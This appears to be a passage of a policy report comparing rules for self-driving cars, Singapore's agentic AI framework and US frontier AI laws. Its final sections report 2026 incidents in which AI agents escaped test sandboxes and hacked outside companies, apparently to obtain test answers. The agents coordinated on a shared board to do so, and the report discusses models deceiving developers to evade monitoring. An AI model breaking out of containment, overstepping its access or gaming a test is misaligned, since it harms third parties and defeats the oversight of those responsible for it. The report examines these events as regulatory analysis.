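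If the car has an authorised feature and he is using it where the authorisation allows, he is the user-in-charge and is not criminally liable for how the car drove. The van's driver does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, because under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays her when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, which could be the company behind the car. The government can take action against that company, and specialist inspectors can investigate the cause without assigning blame.

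An insurer pays the £90,000 either way. The Act changes whether the man faces prosecution and whether the government can hold a company responsible.

The user-in-charge's immunity has limits, because Parliament treats him as the driver for most other purposes. He must not be drunk, and he is still responsible for unpaid tolls. If the car signals him to take over, his immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The Act does not fix that time, but it must be long enough for him to prepare. The car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it crashes because it failed to do so, he keeps his immunity.

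### Careful and competent

The Act requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, proposes setting the standard at that level and no higher. It describes this as more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

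The Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed the law before the Act, had considered two alternatives, which would have required a vehicle either to match a driver who never causes an accident or to be safer overall than the average driver. When an earlier government consulted on "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for machines that never get tired. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that going beyond a planned UN regulation would delay the safety benefits.

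"Careful and competent" has no clear definition either, so the government has based its draft on behaviour that examiners can test, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions.

The main alternative, counting deaths, would take too long. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. To be 95% confident that a new system has a death rate no higher than that, a company would need to drive roughly this far without a single death:

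miles ≈ 3 ÷ deaths per mile = 3 ÷ 0.000000005 = 600 million

Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* says that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had reported about 220 million autonomous miles by March 2026. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared with those of human drivers sooner. The UK government cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, covering 56.7 million miles, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The government adds that the results come from one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain.

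A good average safety record can also hide mistakes that a careful driver would rarely make. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California, after the company had recalled 3,900 cars in June over a similar problem. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the state banned Waymo from its motorways the following week. A standard based on behaviour could treat the construction-zone incident as a failure even if the company's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is true. The British government will need evidence of both crash rates and driving behaviour, since a road test is unlikely to include every unusual situation.

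### The timetable and the London pilots

Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and the consultation on the draft closed only in September 2026. Ministers must also write the detailed rules for authorising vehicles and licensing operators. An earlier call for evidence, the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, covered these rules among other subjects. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* sets a target of 2027 for having the Act fully in place, and the Department for Transport has said this will happen in the second half of that year.

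One part of the regime, a permit scheme for companies that want to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles, came into force early, on 15 May 2026. It also covers trials with no safety driver. Applications opened on 22 May, when the Department for Transport suggested in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) that people might be able to book journeys by the end of the year.

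Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September. The service uses ordinary minicab licences instead of the new permits, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. In law, each car is a minicab with very advanced driver assistance. A licensed driver has to sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey.

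Waymo had hoped to open a full service in London by September, and in October it was still aiming for 2026, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year*. In mid-November it still had no permit, and Auto Express did not expect the service before 2027.

Part of the delay comes from a disagreement over who should decide. The national government grants the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, which had not yet published its guidelines. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should have the licensing power itself, as it does for taxis. The committee doubted that safety figures from American cities would hold on London's streets, and it had not heard convincing plans for helping passengers who fall ill or are assaulted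 when there is no driver who might help.

Britain's experience is evidence against waiting for autonomous systems to arrive before legislating. Parliament passed the Act more than two years before London had a robotaxi service of any kind, and it left most technical details to regulations that ministers can change. The Act fits the distinction made earlier between prescribing a design, which is risky when little is known, and deciding who is responsible. But the evidence will be incomplete until the government has authorised a vehicle and dealt with a first serious accident.

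### Germany's law of 2021

Germany passed its law three years earlier. Since July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles to operate with no driver in defined areas, such as a shuttle route. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle, and an authority under state law must approve the area.

A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a parked lorry. The supervisor need not watch continuously, because the vehicle must be able to come to a safe stop by itself. The rule gives people power over the vehicle without relying on them to react in time to prevent a crash.

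Germany had less need than Britain for a new rule on compensation, because a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, was already liable for harm from its operation without proof of fault. If the car in the motorway example had been a driverless German shuttle, the van's driver would have claimed from the shuttle's keeper and the keeper's insurer, as after many other accidents. For such vehicles, the law raises the usual limit on this liability for injuries and deaths from €5 million to €10 million per accident. So how many new rules a separate regime needs depends partly on how much the existing law relies on human fault.

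A 2017 German law lets the person at the wheel look away while certain systems drive, but treats whoever switched the system on as the driver. That person must stay alert enough to take over when the car alerts them or when the need is obvious. The British immunity is clearer for the user, though it also depends on a successful handover.

In late 2022 the federal authority granted an early approval under the 2021 law, which allowed Bosch and Mercedes-Benz to run a driverless parking system in only one garage at Stuttgart airport. Drivers left their cars at the entrance, and the cars parked themselves.

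### Driver assistance that people treat as self-driving

Both countries' rules depend on a clear distinction between assistance and self-driving, but drivers often don't make it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2025) calls it "mode confusion" when a driver wrongly believes that an assistance system can fully control the car.

The best evidence comes from Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 reported crashes and closed its investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls on driver attention, but crashes continued,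 and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

Courts have begun to divide the blame for crashes between drivers and manufacturers. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury held the driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a company can be liable for a system that requires supervision, but it came six years after the crash and does not settle how later cases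 will be decided.

The name of a system affects what people expect of it. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any of the other manufacturers' names. In December 2025 a California judge found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing was misleading.

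Under the British Act, from 7 January 2027, companies may describe a vehicle to British consumers with eight protected terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", only if the government has recognised it as able to drive itself safely and legally. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) notes that companies may still use the words for a specific feature, such as "autonomous emergency braking". In a policy paper quoted by Pinsent Masons, the transport department argues that overselling driver assistance undermines trust in both driver assistance and self-driving technology.

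"Autopilot" is not on the list, but a broader offence in the Act could cover it. That offence applies to any business communication likely to make people think that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Prosecutors would have to show that the name was likely to confuse drivers, and surveys like the American one would help them. "Full Self-Driving" looks much easier to challenge because it contains a protected term.

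Marketing rules cannot fully solve the problem, because drivers also learn from using the car. In another Insurance Institute survey, published in 2022, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users. The name Super Cruise does not suggest that the car can drive unsupervised, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. After thousands of uneventful miles, watching the road probably feels as pointless as reading a file when the recommendation is always right. Cameras that track the driver's gaze address this habit more directly than rules about names, though a driver can look at the road and still think about something else.

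### What general AI systems lack

Because California already had a separate regime for self-driving vehicles, it knew which company to contact and could restrict the service where it had failed. In November, six days after Waymo's cars entered the construction zone, the state banned them from motorways but left them on city streets. British ministers will be able to change an authorisation in much the same way.

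They can do this partly because driving is a bounded task. A car controls its own motion on roads, and traffic law already defines most of what it must not do. A regulator could set similar limits for the office purchasing agent, testing it on a thousand simulated orders and then authorising it to buy stationery from approved suppliers for up to €300 a month with nobody checking. But the test would reveal little about how the same language model would negotiate a lease or choose between job applicants. Authorisation could therefore work for a particular use of a general AI system, but not for everything the system can do.

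Cars are also easier to test than general agents because examiners have long experience of judging human drivers. They can see whether a car stopped for a pedestrian, and most of what a car must do recurs on every journey. There is no equivalent examination for a general agent, which may also lack a safe way to stop. A car in difficulty can usually pull over, but an agent that halts after paying a deposit and before signing the contract may leave its owner worse off.

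General AI systems have identifiable companies behind them, but there are often several, which makes it unclear which one is responsible. One company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. Cars also combine parts and software from many suppliers, so Parliament required one company to accept responsibility before a vehicle can use its self-driving feature. Lawmakers could copy this requirement for agents more easily than the rest of the British regime, because it doesn't depend on the task. It would be harder to enforce for agents, because anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and run an agent at home without telling a regulator, whereas a car has a number plate and the police can seize it.

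## Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents: autonomy as a matter of degree

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, published a guide for organisations that use AI agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presented it as a world first in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA advises organisations to decide how much each agent may do alone and to strengthen their controls as that amount grows. Singapore's government has not set a yes-or-no test for agents like the one in British car law for whether a vehicle can drive itself.

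IMDA revised the text within four months. Version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dated 20 May, draws on comments from more than 60 companies. The additions include risks that arise when several agents interact, ways to check whether human reviewers are paying attention, and more case studies.

### Limits on what an agent can do

IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. In IMDA's scheme, autonomy makes mistakes more likely, while the harm from a mistake depends on other factors, such as what data the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions.

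IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. The office purchasing agent needs a supplier's catalogue and an order form, but not the payroll. IMDA also prefers building limits into the surrounding software over relying on written instructions, because an agent may ignore or "forget" an instruction. If the agent must not buy from a certain supplier, blocking that supplier's site is safer than telling the agent to avoid it.

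Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department, so that the organisation can trace what it did. Its permissions should generally expire and not pass to other agents. As a rule of thumb, people should not give an agent more access than they have themselves, which stops a junior employee from using an agent to open files she is not allowed to read.

The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, shows how such limits can replace approval of each act. Instead of approving every salary, the human resources director decides before each monthly run which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. An overpayment might still go through if it doesn't push the total over the limit.

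### Who answers for the agent

IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee the agent accountable for what it does. Leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the rules and report faults. If outside companies supply the model, the agent or its tools, IMDA advises the organisation to set out those companies' obligations in contracts. If a supplier won't provide adequate logs or security, the organisation should restrict the agent or look for another supplier.

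A large bank can bargain for such terms, but a firm with ten employees will usually have to accept whatever a model developer offers. The advice also doesn't settle who is liable for an agent's errors. At the launch, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said it was "too early" to determine that, but that consumer protection law still applied, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

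### Approval and monitoring

IMDA recommends that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own checkpoints. The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that need approval, but elsewhere it describes agents that ask only before payments above a set amount, so it is unclear whether the office agent should wait for approval before buying a €12 box of pens.

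Dayos, a Singapore automation company, decided how much autonomy its agent should have for each type of IT desk request based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos treats the automated requests as fully reversible, which seems optimistic for passwords. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor could copy files, and resetting the password again would not undo that.

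IMDA acknowledges that approvals lose their value when reviewers stop reading the requests. It suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since rare overrides and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. Planting a few errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as researchers do, would be a better test. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for both approvals and rejections, so that approving isn't the easier choice.

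To catch what reviewers miss, IMDA advises organisations to log each step an agent takes, set alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access, and halt the agent while someone investigates any serious event. If no approver can be reached, the agent should not act. Logs also help explain errors. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details the application did not require. Its recorded reasoning sometimes contained the assumption that it had to pass on everything it had received.

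### A voluntary framework

This advice is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. Members of Singapore's Parliament have repeatedly asked about binding rules. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and named no trigger. In July, Alex Yeo asked whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about employment. MDDI pointed to existing laws and promised to act where they proved inadequate. A third member asked about mandatory rules in August, and MDDI referred him to the July answer.

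The government's position shifted slightly after several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside their instructions. On 7 October, a senior minister of state told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, IMDA released a kit for testing agents. Testers check whether an agent got the right result, and also which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA also announced the first five testing firms, each accredited for one year (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*).

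Singapore is still waiting to legislate, as the United States did after its 2020 memorandum, but it is paying much closer attention. IMDA is collecting evidence and revising its advice as companies use agents. The government has not said what evidence would persuade it to make any of that advice compulsory.

### Five roles for the user

IMDA adapted its description of human involvement from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user. To compare the levels, suppose the office agent orders a €90 toner cartridge that does not fit the printer and that the seller won't take back.

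| Level and user's role | How the office agent works | Who could have prevented the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The manager chooses each item and tells the agent to order it | The manager, who chose the cartridge |
| 2. Collaborator | Both add items to a basket, which she can edit or take over at any time | The manager, by checking what the agent added |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans the order and asks for her preferences and expertise | The manager, if the agent asked about the printer |
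| 4. Approver | The agent orders alone but asks before spending over €100 | Whoever set the €100 limit |
| 5. Observer | The agent orders everything, and she can only read the log or switch it off | Whoever let it order alone |

The manager's employer probably bears the €90 loss at every level, because it gave the agent the means to buy. But at Level 4 it would be unfair to blame the manager unless she set the limit, since the agent never showed her the order. As the level rises, responsibility moves from the person using the agent to the people who configured and built it, though this is more a judgment about fairness than settled law. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for assessing agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

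Feng and his colleagues also identify design problems at particular levels. At Level 2, developers have to work out how a user can take over smoothly mid-task. At Level 4, they have to keep users from approving requests without thinking. At Level 5, they have to decide what happens after someone presses the emergency switch.

IMDA's framework has only four levels. It leaves out the consultant level, and at its lowest level a person approves every action the agent proposes instead of choosing the actions herself. An organisation that reports using "the lowest level of autonomy" could therefore mean either that a person chooses each action or that a person approves what the agent proposes.

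Scales of automation go back at least to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and some cause worse confusion. Morris and colleagues, whose scheme is described in *Defining AI Agents*, use "consultant" for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of an agent that leads. Another scale in the same compendium runs from systems that can do a single automated task to those that can do a range of them, so it measures breadth of ability as much as independence.

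The compendium also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Feng and colleagues give two existing research systems as examples of Level 5: Voyager, which explores the video game *Minecraft*, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers. Both can be true, because an agent can work without a user's help in a narrow setting and still be unable to perform every task without oversight. Lawmakers who used the term "full autonomy" would have to choose between these meanings.

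### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue against building agents at the top of the scale. They define these as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They assessed products and research against values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Many agents can already take actions that nobody defined beforehand, so their developers cannot list everything that needs a safeguard.

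Mitchell and her colleagues cite a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before officers checked other warning systems and found no attack. A system with authority to respond by itself might have started a war. Mitchell and her colleagues favor semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control, but they accept that the risks of these agents still depend on the task and on what the people do.

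*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) supports a similar prohibition, but for systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. The two prohibitions differ slightly, because an agent could write unlimited code to pursue a goal a person gave it.

One reply is that the code-based definition identifies the wrong agents. The office agent could spend a company's money for months without supervision and never write code. A programming agent writes and runs code all day, but may do so on an isolated computer where it can damage nothing. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that isolation is a predefined constraint, so the programming agent is not fully autonomous. That is fair, but their objection is then to the absence of limits, so the prohibition should refer to limits instead of code.

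Critics can also deny that risk always rises with autonomy. Voyager needs no user, but its actions affect only a game of *Minecraft*. An agent's action-space matters at least as much as its autonomy, as IMDA recognises. This objection weakens the case for banning autonomy everywhere, but not the case for banning autonomous agents with access to power grids or weapons.

The hardest objection for Mitchell and her colleagues to answer is that human control often fails. Reviewers miss many of the errors software makes, and IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale. A ban might leave people nominally in charge of agents whose actions they cannot follow. The officers in 1980 could catch the error because they had separate evidence to compare with the computers' warning, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's own account has no such evidence. So the paper makes a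 strong case for keeping people in charge of rare, catastrophic decisions, but a weaker one for a general ban.

### How much autonomy agents have, and what developers disclose

Most agents that businesses use still have limited autonomy. In a survey of 306 people who build or run agents, published in December 2025, Melissa Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents in regular use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The respondents were volunteers, so the sample may not be typical.

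According to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Users seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, although a typical stretch lasted less than a minute.

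Anthropic sampled actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 73% involved a person in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. The first figure may be too high, because the company used its own model to judge the actions and could not see everything that happened outside its systems. At the estimated 0.8% rate, an agent service that performs a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible actions daily.

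Agents are also making more use of tools that change something, such as a file or an account. Merlin Stein of Britain's AI Security Institute studied 177,000 published tools for agents and found that such tools rose from 27% of use to 65% in the 16 months to February 2026. Agents' action-space can therefore grow even if users keep the same approval settings.

Developers disclose much less about safety than about what their agents can do. Stephen Casper and colleagues examined 67 agents for an index published in early 2025. Only 19% had a public safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. Leon Staufer and colleagues published a new edition in February 2026, covering 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developer disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. The two editions selected agents differently,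 so they do not show a trend.

Staufer and his colleagues also used the five user roles to classify products. Chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser were at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were often at a low level while someone was designing an agent and at a high level after its release. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety results for their behaviour as agents. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, but buyers who want to follow IMDA's advice cannot rely on unpublished results.

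### When the user can change the level

Many products have no fixed level of autonomy. CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, asks before it edits a file or runs a command, according to a case study by IMDA. Approval to edit lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Users and organisations can also relax the default settings for low-risk work. As a programmer grants more approvals, their role can therefore change within hours from approving the agent's actions to observing them.

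Such a change can have legal consequences. In Kazakhstan, switching off approval requests would seem to move an agent whose decisions are reversible from low to medium autonomy, unless the classification depends only on the developer's design. In the EU, an employer who lets an agent reject job applicants without review can bring those rejections under the GDPR's restrictions, even though the software hasn't changed.

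A legislature could classify each product by the highest level of autonomy it allows, so that developers could not avoid the rules by shipping a cautious default that is easy to turn off. But an office that approves every order would then have to use a product regulated as if nobody approved them. Classifying by the default setting would burden developers less, but Anthropic's figures suggest that many users would soon change the default. Classifying by the setting in use is the most accurate, but a regulator would need the agent's logs to apply it and could not tell from the setting whether the person clicking "approve" has read anything.

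Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and states the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. A certificate would give buyers a clear limit, but it would also have to specify the agent's tools. An agent certified for Level 5 when it could only use a stationery catalogue should not keep that status after someone connects it to the company's bank account. Developers would therefore need a new assessment whenever an important part changed, and customers who add their own tools could quickly make a certificate out of date.

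It would be better to divide the duties between developers and the organisations that use their agents. Developers control which settings exist, so their obligations, including a duty to keep a reliable record of changes, should depend on the highest level of autonomy they offer. Organisations should be responsible for the level they choose and the tools they connect. In the office, the employer could then set a €100 ceiling that the manager may lower but not raise. If someone raised it anyway, the log would record who did so and when, and the developer would not be responsible for a choice it had left to the customer.

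## US frontier AI laws and bills, 2025 to 2026: rules triggered by computing power and catastrophic risk

Singapore's advice depends on how much an AI agent may do alone. Three US states have passed binding laws for the most capable models, and a company's duties under them depend mainly on how much computing power it used in training and how much it earns. These separate rules for very capable AI came about five years after the White House proposed leaving strong AI out of its guidance. Congress has not passed any, although members of both parties have introduced bills. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company's computers, and California officials concluded that the only one of these state laws then in force did not require OpenAI to report it.

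### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which was narrower and less strict and took effect in January 2026. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53 too.

The law covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because a "frontier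 developer" must have used that much computing power itself.

All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a model, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most other duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model and protect it from theft. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

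Under SB 53, each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law requires it to do what it has said it will do. The law does not specify how safe a model must be, and no official can use it to stop a release. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Developers below the revenue cutoff must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

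An early dispute over SB 53 showed a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had complied, and that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its own framework. Officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating. A loosely drafted framework is harder to enforce, and SB 53 does little to discourage loose drafting.

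### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires assessments of "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

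SB 53 therefore treats autonomy as one of the ways a disaster could happen, but it covers models based on the computing power used to train them, not on their autonomy. A model that only gives advice can be covered, while an agent that runs a power station unsupervised is not if it is built on a model below the computing threshold.

Whether an incident counts as a catastrophe under the law depends on the size of the harm as well as its cause. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed records at forty hospitals, causing $900 million in damage but hurting nobody, the damage would be $100 million below the threshold. A high threshold keeps developers from having to plan for every software fault, which is reasonable for a law about the worst risks. It works less well for reporting, because an escape that does little damage may be the best warning of a more harmful one.

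### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The two laws now require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

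Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The auditor could at least notice when a company has reinterpreted its own framework.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
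|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the financial regulator | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
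| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

These laws and bills are also good evidence that early rules shape later ones. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold above which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the same threshold appears in the California and New York laws, a failed Utah bill and the main federal bill. It may have lasted partly because it is convenient, but the figures of 50 injured people and $1 billion in damage have also spread, and legislators would be very unlikely to choose those exact figures independently. Mistakes have spread too. The three state laws define a "critical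 safety incident" identically, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and this definition failed its first serious test.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a secure testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose researchers had argued against building fully autonomous agents. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's staff had not authorised an attack on another company. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, essentially to steal the test answers. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

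Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Two earlier OpenAI incidents came to light later. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the EU's reporting rules cover may be part of the reason.

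In California, whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach depended on four categories of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
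- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The loss-of-control category, which sounds the most relevant, did not apply because the breach injured nobody. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI was less certain. The deception category requires no injury, and it is not obvious that a hacking test counts as one designed to make a model deceive its developer. But somebody would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than just getting past its barriers, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A company could dispute these points for much longer than 15 days.

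The computing threshold identified the right kind of company here, and the law lists a cyberattack without human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could begin. The gap was that companies had to report most incidents only if they caused injury or enormous damage. New York's and Illinois's laws have the same gap, so their 72-hour deadlines would not clearly have applied either.

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a model to others, but the agents in these incidents acted before any release. California's legislators partly foresaw this and required developers' frameworks to address risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight. But developers submit summaries of those risks every few months, and according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents got into Hugging Face within hours.

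Ordinary law has a similar difficulty. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so it is hard to apply to a company whose AI agents chose the target and whose employees did not know about the attack. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would be closer to German law on driverless shuttles, which holds the keeper liable without proof of fault.

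### Superintelligence in the federal bills

Hawley had already worked with Senator Richard Blumenthal on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, a bill about the most advanced systems. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also give Congress a plan for overseeing such systems, with nationalisation among the options for superintelligence.

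The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could get round human control. A system has to meet all three conditions, whereas meeting any one of the White House's 2020 descriptions of strong AI was enough. Computing power determines which models enter the programme, and testers then look for signs of superintelligence. This is a sensible way to use a vague concept, because officials can examine a model without anyone first having to prove that it is superintelligent.

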